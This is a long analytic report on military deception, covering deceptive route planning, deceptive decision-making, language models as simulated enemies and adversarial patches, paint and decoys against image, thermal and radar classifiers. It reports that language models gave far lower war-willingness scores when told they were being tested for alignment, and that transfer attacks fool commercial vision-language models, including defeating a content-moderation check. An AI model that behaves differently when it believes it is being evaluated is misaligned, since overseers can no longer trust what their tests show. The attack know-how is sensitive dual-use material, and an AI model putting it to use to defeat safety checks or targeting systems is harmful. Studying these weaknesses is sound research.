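A side that expects its opponent to read its plans can choose its movements accordingly. Researchers call this deceptive planning. Like a radar that masks its goal, the planner gives up some performance to mislead whoever is watching. Liu and colleagues write what the planner maximises at each step as a weighted sum:

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × deception

The weight ω ranges from 0, where the planner ignores the observer, to 1, where it considers only the observer. To measure deception, the planner needs a model of how the observer draws conclusions. Liu and colleagues use a common model in which the observer assumes that people and machines take roughly efficient routes. The observer lowers the probability of a destination for each step the traveller would have wasted if it were going there.

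Imagine a drone on a square grid that moves one square at a time. Its real destination, A, is three squares left and three squares up from its start. A false destination, B, is three squares right and three up. The observer begins by thinking them equally likely. A step away from a destination wastes two steps, the step itself and the one needed to undo it. If W is the number of wasted steps for each destination, the observer's probability for A is

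P(A) = e^(−W_A) / (e^(−W_A) + e^(−W_B))

A first step to the left wastes nothing on the way to A and two steps on the way to B, so P(A) rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A first step to the right lowers it to 0.12. A step up leads towards both and changes nothing. Here is P(A) after each step on three routes:

| Step | Left three, then up three | Up three, then left three | Right one, up three, left four |
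|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 6 | arrives | arrives | 0.88 |
| 7 | | | 0.98 |
| 8 | | | arrives |

Going up first keeps the observer uncertain for half of the journey and adds no steps, since both direct routes take six. Actively misleading the observer requires a detour that adds two steps, making the route a third longer.

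Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on ω. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the deception at each step is the probability of B minus that of A. Total deception is then about −2.7 for going up first and +0.3 for the detour, so the detour is better once ω exceeds about 0.4. Above about 0.5, the drone scores best by pacing up and down just below B for ever, because the gain from deception at every step there exceeds the movement penalty. A planner therefore needs some separate guarantee that the drone will reach A.

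The detour also helps less than it seems to. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, whose work Liu and colleagues build on, define the last deceptive point as the last place on a route where the real destination does not yet look the most likely. For both the detour and the up-first route, this is the square midway between A and B, three steps from A, so the observer gets three steps' warning either way. The detour's two extra steps help only if the observer sends forces to B in the meantime.

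On larger maps, Liu and colleagues averaged a similar deception score over whole routes. An honest traveller scored −0.24 and their most deceptive one −0.009, where zero means the true destination looks no likelier than the best alternative. Even strong deception only left the observing algorithm with a roughly even choice between the two destinations, and some of the routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

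People were easier to mislead than the algorithm. The researchers showed partial routes to 69 volunteers and warned them that the traveller might be hiding its destination. The volunteers' guesses were close to random a quarter of the way along, even for honest routes. At the three-quarter mark, the deceptive routes still misled them on average, but the algorithm favoured the right destination. The warning probably also led the volunteers to suspect the honest traveller of deception.

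### Three kinds of false conclusion

In the grid example, the only wrong answer is B. When there are more possible answers, the deceiver has to choose what kind of mistake to cause. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti et al., 2025) distinguishes diversionary deception, which leads the observer to any wrong conclusion, from targeted deception, which leads the observer to a particular one. In equivocal deception, the observer finds the real goal and a chosen false one equally likely. On the grid, going up first is equivocal for three steps, and the detour is targeted at B.

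They describe behaviour by x, which records how often the system is in each state and takes each action, with later steps counting for less. Honest behaviour is x*. The planner maximises the task reward plus a deception term with weight β:

- diversionary: +β Σ (x − x*)², which rewards any departure from honest behaviour
- targeted: −β Σ (x − x_target)², which penalises departures from the behaviour that the false goal would produce
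- equivocal: −β (time at real goals − time at false goals)²

They also require the system to visit its real goals at some minimum rate, which rules out the endless pacing near B.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated computer network with one real machine and four decoys. An attacker watched all five, used IRL to infer each one's goal, and attacked the one that seemed most important. The table gives the results for the most elaborate of the three IRL methods they tried, at the lowest weight they report as sufficient for each kind of deception.

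| Deception | Weight β | Attacker's choice in 100 runs | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Real machine 99 or 100 times | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | Real machine 0 times | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | Chosen decoy 100 times | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | Real machine 36 times, chosen decoy 64 | 99.99% |

(The weights are not comparable between rows, because the terms measure different things.)

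The set-up probably explains much of why these losses are so small. The decoys earn only 1 per cent of what the real machine earns, so they can behave oddly while barely reducing the total. A tank battalion would have no comparable decoys unless somebody built them.

Raising the weight β doesn't always increase deception either. When the researchers raised it to 0.9 in the diversionary case, the attacker found the real machine 42 times in 100, twice as often as by blind guessing. The term rewards behaviour that differs from honest behaviour, but such behaviour can still reveal which machine is real.

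Kim and colleagues also prove upper limits on the loss of reward, which grow in proportion to β. In a second test with two real machines, diversionary deception at a weight of 0.4 kept 99 per cent of the reward, far more than the roughly two-thirds that the proof guarantees. The attacker in all these tests, like the opponent in the radar-masking papers, does not suspect deception.

### Language models as the enemy

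A convincing artificial enemy would let a deceiver test a story in advance, which the planners of Fortitude South could not do. It would also help with training. Many officer courses use scripted opponents, and Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that officers who get to know the script learn to beat the exercise instead of an enemy. They propose using AI to generate opponents that adapt.

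Large language models can play such a part without hand-written rules, but they risk a more fluent version of CADET's illusion. *IFPV* (2026) warns that when a language model checks a plan, the result may show only that the plan reads plausibly. In its military planning system, a model plays the opponent against each candidate plan while a simulator calculates movement, weapon range, hits and damage. The simulator can catch an enemy tank that drives too fast, but it can't show whether a real enemy commander would have sent the tank.

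Researchers can measure how well a model plays a wargame, but a deceiver wants an artificial enemy that makes the same mistakes as the real one, and a stronger player may be worse for that purpose. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports tests of a language-model agent in 16 wargame scenarios against demonstration opponents for each side. The agent won about 19 per cent of its games against the Red opponent and 63 per cent against the Blue one. In one scenario it lost every game against Red and won every game against Blue. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and would probably win more often now.

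The evidence on whether language models decide as a real enemy would is discouraging. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, recounts a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues of models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, a serious fault in a tool meant to imitate a specific one. The paper also describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when others exploited them. Changing the model supplier may therefore change how the enemy behaves in a wargame.

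A change of wording can also shift a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Chupilkin then added one sentence to tell the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values, and the average fell to 7.3. Every model's score dropped, and one went from 26.8 to almost zero.

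The reasons behind the scores seemed to change as well. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 of them with it. A deceiver who rehearsed on the models without the sentence would therefore try to make an attack look hopeless, but one who rehearsed with it would try to make the attack look likely to kill many civilians. Chupilkin did not compare the models with people, so the experiment can't show which version is closer to a real leader.

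*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tests several models more realistically, using geopolitical simulations from education and professional training. These simulations have fixed roles, a limited set of actions and regular rounds of decisions, whereas most earlier studies let the models act freely in invented settings. They are therefore a better test of whether models behave like the people who train with them. But those people are only simulating a crisis, so a model that behaves like them would not necessarily behave like an enemy government in a real one.

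### When the enemy stops fitting the model

Every method in this section relies on the enemy continuing to behave as it did in the examples. Human staffs have the same weakness. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, found that staff officers in the RAID games often applied a pattern they had learned earlier or a rule from doctrine, then discounted evidence against it. Against a Red side that kept inventing new tactics, this often led to gross errors. RAID's estimates were more accurate on average, and Kott and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to these human biases.

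But RAID also worked from built-in models of Red's weapons and tactics, and part of it predicted Red's behaviour by matching it to what Red had done before. Kott and Milks point out that the error of such a system depends on the skill of the deceiver as much as on the software, so a system that passes its tests against one deceiver may fail against another. This is why they compared RAID with a human staff working from the same kind of information. The comparison shows which did better against those Red players, but not how either would do against a cleverer enemy.

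An enemy who knows the model can make it overconfident. Suppose Blue's model uses exercise records showing that Red brings up bridging equipment before 90 per cent of its river crossings and 10 per cent of its feints. If crossings and feints are equally common, a sighting of bridging equipment means a 90 per cent chance of a real crossing. If Red learns this and starts bringing up the equipment for 90 per cent of its feints too, the chance after a sighting falls to 50 per cent, the same as without one, but Blue's model still gives 90 per cent.

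The model's output would not reveal the change, so Blue has to compare the model's predictions with what happens afterwards. If the 90 per cent figure were right, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in a thousand times. Blue could therefore notice fairly soon if Red attempts many crossings, but there may be only one landing on the scale of Normandy.

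## Attacking an enemy classifier through a stand-in model

Unlike a commander, a classifier gives the same output for the same data until somebody retrains it, so a deceiver can rehearse against a copy. An attack developed on an exact copy, including its parameters, is a white-box attack. More often the deceiver has no access to the model's design or parameters and has to make a black-box attack. In some black-box attacks, the attacker sends the target many inputs and learns from its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a stricter version in which the attacker sends no inputs, which is closer to the position of someone facing an enemy drone.

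To build a stand-in model, the deceiver guesses what the enemy's classifier has to tell apart and what images it learned from, collects similar images, and trains a classifier on them. The deceiver then calculates which change to an input most increases the stand-in's error and shows the changed input to the enemy. This relies on the change also misleading the real classifier, which is called transfer. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which deals with target recognition in radar images, treats a stand-in as the practical route because attackers can rarely work on the target model directly.

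### Finding the most damaging change

Whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, an attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the attacker looks for

x_adv = arg max L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, and f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image x′. The loss, L, grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. ε limits the size of the change. In most of the digital tests below, it applies to each pixel value separately, so with ε = 16/255, no value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 6 per cent of the range.

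The simplest way to approximate the answer is to take one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so the method moves every value by the full ε, up where that increases the loss and down where it doesn't.

Suppose a classifier uses only an object's heat contrast, x₁, and how closely its colour matches the surroundings, x₂, both between 0 and 1. Its score is s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, and it gives "tank" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A tank with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.65. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, its gradient is about (−1.42, 0.71). If ε is 0.2, the deceiver therefore lowers the heat contrast to 0.4 and raises the colour match to 0.6. The score drops to −0.6 and the probability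 to 0.35, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses the tank.

The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs: 0.2 × (4 + 2) = 1.2. Real images have far more features, about 150,000 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If each had a weight of 0.001, moving every feature by 0.06 in the right direction would shift the score by about 9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.02. A change too faint for people to notice can therefore alter the label.

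### When a change transfers

Suppose the enemy's classifier uses s = 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, which the deceiver doesn't know. The same change cuts the probability of "tank" from 0.60 to 0.31, because both it and the stand-in learned to count heat as evidence for a tank and a close colour match as evidence against one. But if most of the tanks in the enemy's training images wore good camouflage, the classifier might have learned s = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The change would then raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.65, making the tank easier to find.

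A change can also fit the stand-in too closely to work well on other classifiers. Wang and colleagues altered images to fool one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on others. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 49 per cent of the time and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 55 per cent. Taking ten smaller steps, and recalculating the gradient each time, raised the rate for ResNet-50 to 99.6 per cent but lowered it for VGG-16 to 36.5 per cent, because the extra steps mostly fitted the changes to ResNet-50. The ten-step method fooled a vision transformer, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with one another, only 7.5 per cent of the time.

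Better methods look for changes that don't depend on such peculiarities. One uses the gradients at slightly different versions of the image, and it fooled VGG-16 in 71 per cent of cases and the transformer in 32 per cent. Another method in the same comparison fooled them in 85 and 46 per cent of cases, respectively.

A physical object adds a further difficulty, since the deceiver can't choose the angle, distance or light in which the enemy sees it. The attacker then maximises the average loss over many viewing conditions:

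δ* = arg max E_T [ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, T is a transformation drawn at random, such as a rotation or a change of size, and E_T is the average over those draws. Roughly speaking, a pattern that lowers the tank score by 1.2 when seen from one side and raises it by 0.4 from the other lowers it by 0.4 on average, so the program would choose a pattern that lowers it by 0.7 from both.

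*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses a close variant of this formula, with rotations of up to 3 degrees and shifts and resizing of up to 3 per cent. A military deceiver would need a far wider range, because a drone may view a vehicle from any direction. The transformations would also have to cover how a sensor turns paint or metal into pixels, and only physical trials can check whether they do.

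### RAND's test of what knowledge is worth

In the RAND study of operational feasibility, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the target, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of about 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. The network labelled 73 per cent of clean images correctly. The attacker used the one-step method and could alter every pixel. An attacker who did not know the network's architecture (its layout of layers and connections) had to train a stand-in with a different one.

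| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with its parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

(The report describes the target as having 64 hidden layers in one place and three layers in another, so it is unclear how wrong the attacker's guess of 32 was.)

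Even the least informed attacker brought the classifier close to chance, since random guessing among ten labels would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researchers then blurred the images used to train that attacker's stand-in, to imitate a deceiver whose images come from a different sensor. The attack was only slightly weaker, leaving the target with 20 per cent accuracy instead of 18.

RAND still advises the Pentagon to protect its training data and parameters, although revealing them gave attackers only a minor advantage in these tests. RAND suggests that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that an attacker who trains independently ends up with nearly the same model. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to apply the figures to military systems. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and show a single object. A targeting system may have to find a vehicle in a wide scene and tell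 one type of tank from another in thermal or radar data. The deceiver may have very little such data. Blurring imitates only one way two armies' data could differ.

The target was also a weak classifier by CIFAR-10 standards, chosen because it was quick to train. The report does not state the size limit on the pixel changes or the effect of random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the 55-point fall came from the attacker's calculations.

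### Black-box tests with hidden help

In many black-box tests, the attacker knows more about the target than the term implies. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 published attacks. In all 18, the stand-in and the target shared class labels, and in nearly all, their training data overlapped too.

To remove this help, they trained stand-ins on images scraped from Flickr and Google, with about 1,000 training images for each of up to 25 classes, including tanks, submarines and warplanes. The targets were standard networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. Attacks built with four stand-ins together cut the targets' accuracy by 58 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when the same four architectures were trained on ImageNet, like the targets.

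The number and quality of the stand-ins mattered more than the shared data. A single stand-in that could only separate one class from everything else produced a cut of 21 per cent, and three of that kind produced 34. Three stand-ins that could each tell about 25 classes apart produced 54. So a deceiver interested only in tanks would do better to train the stand-in on other classes too, such as buses, birds and aircraft carriers. But the two sides still had similar photographs, because ImageNet's pictures also came from the web. An army's private thermal images would probably differ more.

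Mamede and colleagues ran what amounts to a much larger version of RAND's experiment, on 60 detectors that separate genuine pictures of faces from manipulated ones. They varied the network, the manipulated images used in training, and the pretraining, which is the general training a network receives before it learns its particular task. They then attacked every detector through each of the others. With full access, both of their attack methods succeeded almost every time. Through a stand-in, the average success rate was 7 per cent for one method and 20 per cent for the other, which allowed for varying viewing conditions. What the stand-in had in common with the target made a large difference:

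| What stand-in and target share | Gain with the standard attack | Gain when allowing for viewing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The same network design | 22 points | 13 points |
| The same pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| The same task data | 3 points | 19 points |
| Only the broad type, convolutional or transformer | 4 points | 7 points |

This is nearly the opposite of RAND's result, where the attacker lost little by knowing nothing about the target classifier. These tests used faces rather than tanks, but the networks are larger and closer to those in current use, and 3,540 pairings for each attack are better evidence than RAND's five.

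The averages understate the danger in one respect. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images could be attacked successfully through at least one stand-in, excluding stand-ins that had the target's network design or its full set of task data. The success rate was then 64 per cent. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know which stand-in to use for each image. Some of the remaining stand-ins shared the target's pretraining, an advantage many attackers would also have, since pretrained networks are often free to download.

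### Transfer between object detectors

Most military uses need a detector as well as a classifier, and the evidence on attacking detectors through a stand-in is mixed. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests of printed patterns, or patches, meant to hide pedestrians. Patches made on one version of YOLO, a family of fast convolutional detectors, defeated another version 87 per cent of the time. Against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them, patches made on YOLO versions succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time. Patches made on a transformer detector defeated YOLO about 74 per cent of the time, but patches made on YOLO defeated the transformer only 16 to 62 per cent of the time.

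Yet *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transfer strongly between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. This is probably because the method of making the patch matters as much as the pair of detectors. The type of core network may matter too. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), altered images transferred between models with the same type of core network even when one model detected objects and the other outlined them.

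Some reports of transfer lack a basic control. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made against convolutional detectors also misled transformer classifiers, but left comparison with random patterns to future work. Any bright square stuck on a person hides part of them, so some of the effect may not depend on the stand-in model.

In work closer to military sensing, attacks transfer substantially but unevenly from one model to another. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested detectors that combine visible and infrared drone images of vehicles. A patch made on one detector succeeded 91 per cent of the time against a second and 59 per cent against a third, though all the tests used the same collection of images. In simulations of radar-image classifiers, *SAIPAS* (2025) found that one small network made a very good stand-in. Attacks made with it succeeded 77 per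 cent of the time against one target, while attacks made with other stand-ins lost much of their effect.

Fusing several sensors has not stopped transfer either. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a method that shapes a three-dimensional object to fool a camera detector and a sensor-fusion detector at once. The same object still fooled both systems 54 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the camera detector, and 66 per cent when they replaced the fusion detector. But the method needs scores from working detectors to design the object, and an enemy doesn't publish those.

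### Vision-language models

The largest change since RAND's experiment concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of them use an encoder to convert the picture into numbers, and several good encoders are free to download. The best known is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker can alter a picture of one scene until CLIP encodes it almost like a picture of another, then give it to a commercial model whose workings are secret. The attack succeeds if the model's description of the altered picture resembles its description of the other scene.

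Two attacks of this type from 2025 succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in tests by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Another from the same year managed 35 per cent. Their own method averaged 75 per cent across six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 they tried it on newer ones:

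| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 70% | GPT-5.6, three versions: 56 to 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82% | Claude Opus 5: 76% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% |

An older attack's success rate fell from 45 per cent to between 25 and 32 per cent on the newer OpenAI models, but attacks have improved faster than models' resistance to them. In a smaller test, compressing the pictures as JPEG files reduced the new method's success rate only from 86 to 80 per cent, while a filter that smooths neighbouring pixels reduced it to 61 per cent.

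Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used only three CLIP encoders as stand-ins and sent the targets no trial inputs. Their attack had an average success rate of 77 per cent against ten leading commercial models, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier attack using the same encoders. On six models, success fell from 81 to 48 per cent when the limit on changes to the image was halved from 16/255 to 8/255. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it, and on GPT-5.5 the attack's success rate rose from 64 to 70 per cent.

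The content moderation test comes closest to the military problem of a missed target. GPT-5.5 classified pictures by whether they showed violence or other unsafe content. It detected 76 per cent of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9 per cent after it.

All of these attacks on vision-language models alter a digital picture after the camera has taken it, so their success rates do not predict what paint or netting would achieve. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deceiver who can alter an enemy's pictures this way has already broken into the enemy's network and could do worse damage there. The success rates do show that keeping a model secret gives limited protection when attackers can download encoders that respond to pictures in similar ways.

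### What a military deceiver could know

Captured equipment could reveal the most about an enemy classifier. A drone that recognises targets on board carries its classifier, and engineers who can extract the parameters can make a white-box attack. If encryption prevents that, they may still be able to run the device on a bench, show it thousands of signatures and record its responses. Either way, a software update can make this knowledge out of date, and RAND estimates that an update takes hours. But an enemy who doesn't know about the capture has no particular reason to issue one.

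Public datasets can help a deceiver guess what data an enemy classifier was trained on. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been available from the US Air Force Research Laboratory since the 1990s, and RAND found few public alternatives. A deceiver can therefore assume that many engineers have at least practised on it. But its images come from American radar and show each vehicle centred, so a stand-in trained on MSTAR may poorly imitate a classifier built for another country's sensor.

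The design of the network is easier to guess. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers tend to settle on the same few approaches for each kind of problem. Military images are scarce, so developers often start from an open pretrained model. If the enemy has done so, the deceiver can start from the same model, and Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that this helps about as much as having the enemy's task data.

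Observed reactions are the scarcest kind of knowledge about an enemy classifier. Jalwana and colleagues trained their stand-ins on a target's outputs, but needed 10,000 images per class, far more than a battlefield would provide, to improve the attack by about 5 per cent. A few reactions could still help a deceiver choose between patterns made on different stand-ins. In the deepfake tests, attacks made on a single stand-in succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time on average, while choosing the best stand-in for each image would have raised this to 64 per cent, so using reactions to choose a pattern may help more than using them for further training.

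## Misleading cameras, imaging radar and signal receivers

A deceiver who has found a pattern that fools a classifier in an image file still has to make the enemy's sensor record that pattern. A camera records reflected light, a thermal imager records heat, an imaging radar records echoes of its own pulses, and a radio receiver records transmissions. A change that shows up clearly on one sensor is often invisible to the others.

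### Why printed patterns fade with distance

The usual attack on a camera is a printed patch fixed to the vehicle. Each pixel of an aerial photograph averages the light from a small square of ground. If the squares are 5 centimetres wide, a patch one metre wide fills 20 by 20 pixels. From twice the height it fills 10 by 10, and any detail finer than 10 centimetres blurs into the colours around it. The patch also takes up half as much of the picture's width, and a pattern optimised at one size may have no effect at another.

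Viewing angle, lighting and printing weaken the patch further. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat patch on the roof looks half as deep as it does from directly above, and the vehicle's plain side takes up more of the picture. Sun, shade and glare shift the colours, and no printer can reproduce every colour a screen can show.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured these effects in simulated drone pictures. They optimised a roof decal against a model that outlines vehicles, with full access to the model. (The figures for height cover only views from nearly overhead.)

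| Height of camera | Success rate | Angle from vertical | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 40–50° | 4% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

Lighting mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent from morning to evening. The printer was not the main obstacle either, since limiting the decal to colours measured from a real printer weakened it against some models but strengthened it against others.

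Attacks succeeded much less often when one pattern had to work for every view. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal meant for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. A real deceiver needs the single decal, so the success of an attack tuned to one photograph is poor evidence of what would happen in the field.

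The decal hardly worked against object detectors. On the four tested, it never beat an unoptimised decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. The raw success rate reached 7 per cent, but much of that came from having any decal on the roof.

They also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures. This is weak evidence, because an attack that worked 12 per cent of the time, as this one did in simulation, would have about a one in fifteen chance of failing 21 times in a row. The pictures also came from only seven poses, so they were not independent tries.

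### RAND's Jeep

In the best-known field test, run for RAND in the California desert, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and hired a drone photographer to film it from up to 400 feet. They ran the footage through three detectors, one trained on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, an American military vehicle. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector.

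When the researchers inserted the patches digitally into test images, detection scores fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches disrupted detection only when the drone was below roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A technical paper on what appears to be the same trial is more negative. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The paper and the RAND report probably differ over what counts as working. In the RAND report's examples from 100 feet, the patches disrupted the detectors, which drew boxes around two parts of the Jeep instead of one box around the whole, but a gunner would still know where to aim.

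The printing seems to have been good enough, since close-up phone photographs of the patches produced plenty of false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the scale was wrong. At the resolution of the satellite images, one of the digital patches would have been 48 metres wide, about 40 times wider than the sheet on the Jeep's roof. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

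The trial may understate what a determined deceiver could do, because the researchers optimised only one of the patches to work at varying sizes. Their method was also poorly suited to hiding objects. It looks for a pattern that increases the detector's total error, which a pattern can do by making the detector report objects that aren't there.

In the digital tests, the larger patch reduced the Humvee detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones, from 0.71 to 0.02. But its average recall, which reflects how many of the real vehicles it finds, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found nearly all the Humvees, but it also produced a large number of false alarms. Hartnett and colleagues accept that fixing such a patch to a vehicle is not a practical way to hide it, and say they did so because it was convenient for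 filming against different backgrounds.

The satellite-trained detector provides little evidence either way, because it scored only 0.05 before any attack and its score had little room to drop. The winner of the public competition that used the same images scored 0.28.

### Later trials on cars and clothing

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report better results for the attacker, on real cars and from greater heights. They placed the patches either on the car's roof or on the ground around it. The cameras were about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park. They measured the detector's average confidence that an object was present, as a share of its confidence without the patch.

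| Setting | Position of patch | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | On the roof | 20 to 34% |
| Side street | Around the car | 43 to 75% |
| Car park | On the roof | 21 to 75% |

The detector misses a car if its score falls below the alarm threshold. By these figures, a car that normally scores 0.95 would score 0.33 in the roof patch's least effective side-street result and 0.71 in its least effective car-park result. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car in the side street but find it in the car park.

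In the digital test, patches around the car cut confidence by 86 per cent and patches on the roof by 73 per cent, but outdoors the roof patch did better. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. A random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29 per cent in the digital test, so covering the roof probably explains some of the outdoor effect.

Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the optimisation does not help. It made the patches weaker by their main measure, but those patches reduced the detector's overall accuracy slightly more than patches optimised without simulated weather, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

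These results show that 100 feet is not a natural limit, since 40 and 60 metres are about 130 and 200 feet. The limit depends on the size of the patch, the camera and how well the pattern was optimised for that view. However, the attacker again had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, a 2018 design. The paper's table of outdoor results also cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues, so the trial may be older than the paper.

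Many tests that researchers describe as physical or real-world use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) printed its patterns on 1:24 scale model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a 3D-printed car and a projector in near-darkness, and took few test pictures. A 1:24 model two metres from the camera looks as large as a real car at 48 metres, so such tests can reproduce apparent size and viewing angle fairly well. They leave out haze, glare and the dust that RAND's Jeep threw up as it drove.

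Optimising a pattern for several apparent sizes can at least partly fix its sensitivity to scale. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide a person from drones. In digital tests, 59 per cent of attempts to fool the detector used in optimisation succeeded, rising to 93 per cent when the pattern was also optimised for people at several apparent sizes. The improved pattern fooled seven other detectors between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. The team then printed it on a shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone, and report that it kept working as distance and pose changed. A soldier is a smaller target than a truck, but clothing can show the pattern on every side, while a roof decal covers only the top.

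### Patterns made of heat

A thermal imager records infrared radiation that objects emit, so printed colours mostly disappear. The amount a surface emits depends on its temperature T and its emissivity ε, a number from 0 to 1 for how readily it radiates:

M = ε σ T⁴

Here M is the power emitted per unit area and σ is a physical constant. A deceiver can therefore alter a thermal signature by changing a surface's temperature or emissivity. At 300 kelvin (27°C), lowering the emissivity from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the emission by 11 per cent, about as much as cooling the surface by 9 degrees. The change a thermal camera detects is usually smaller, because a surface that emits less also reflects more of the heat around it.

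Heat flows from warm areas to cool ones, so infrared patterns, unlike painted ones, lose the sharp edges that optimised designs rely on. Their temperatures also drift. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes both problems and proposes surfaces whose emissivity changes with an electrical signal. These could switch patterns quickly as the scene changed, without heating or cooling the surface underneath.

Much of the physical testing has involved people on foot. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), pedestrians wore cold patches in front of an infrared camera on a tripod. A tank would be a harder subject, because its engine, exhaust and tracks heat up at different rates as it drives, and the pattern would have to account for these differences.

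### Reflectors and imaging radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes along its path into an image. It works at night and through cloud. Places with stronger echoes appear brighter in the image. A smooth, flat surface reflects most of the energy away from the radar and looks dark, while metal surfaces that meet at right angles send it back and look bright.

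Ordinary camouflage paint has no effect on a SAR image. Its colours depend on how it reflects visible light, whose wavelength is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, whereas radar waves are centimetres long or longer. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too costly for ground vehicles. They argue that a deceiver has to send energy to the radar, either by reflecting its pulses or by transmitting signals.

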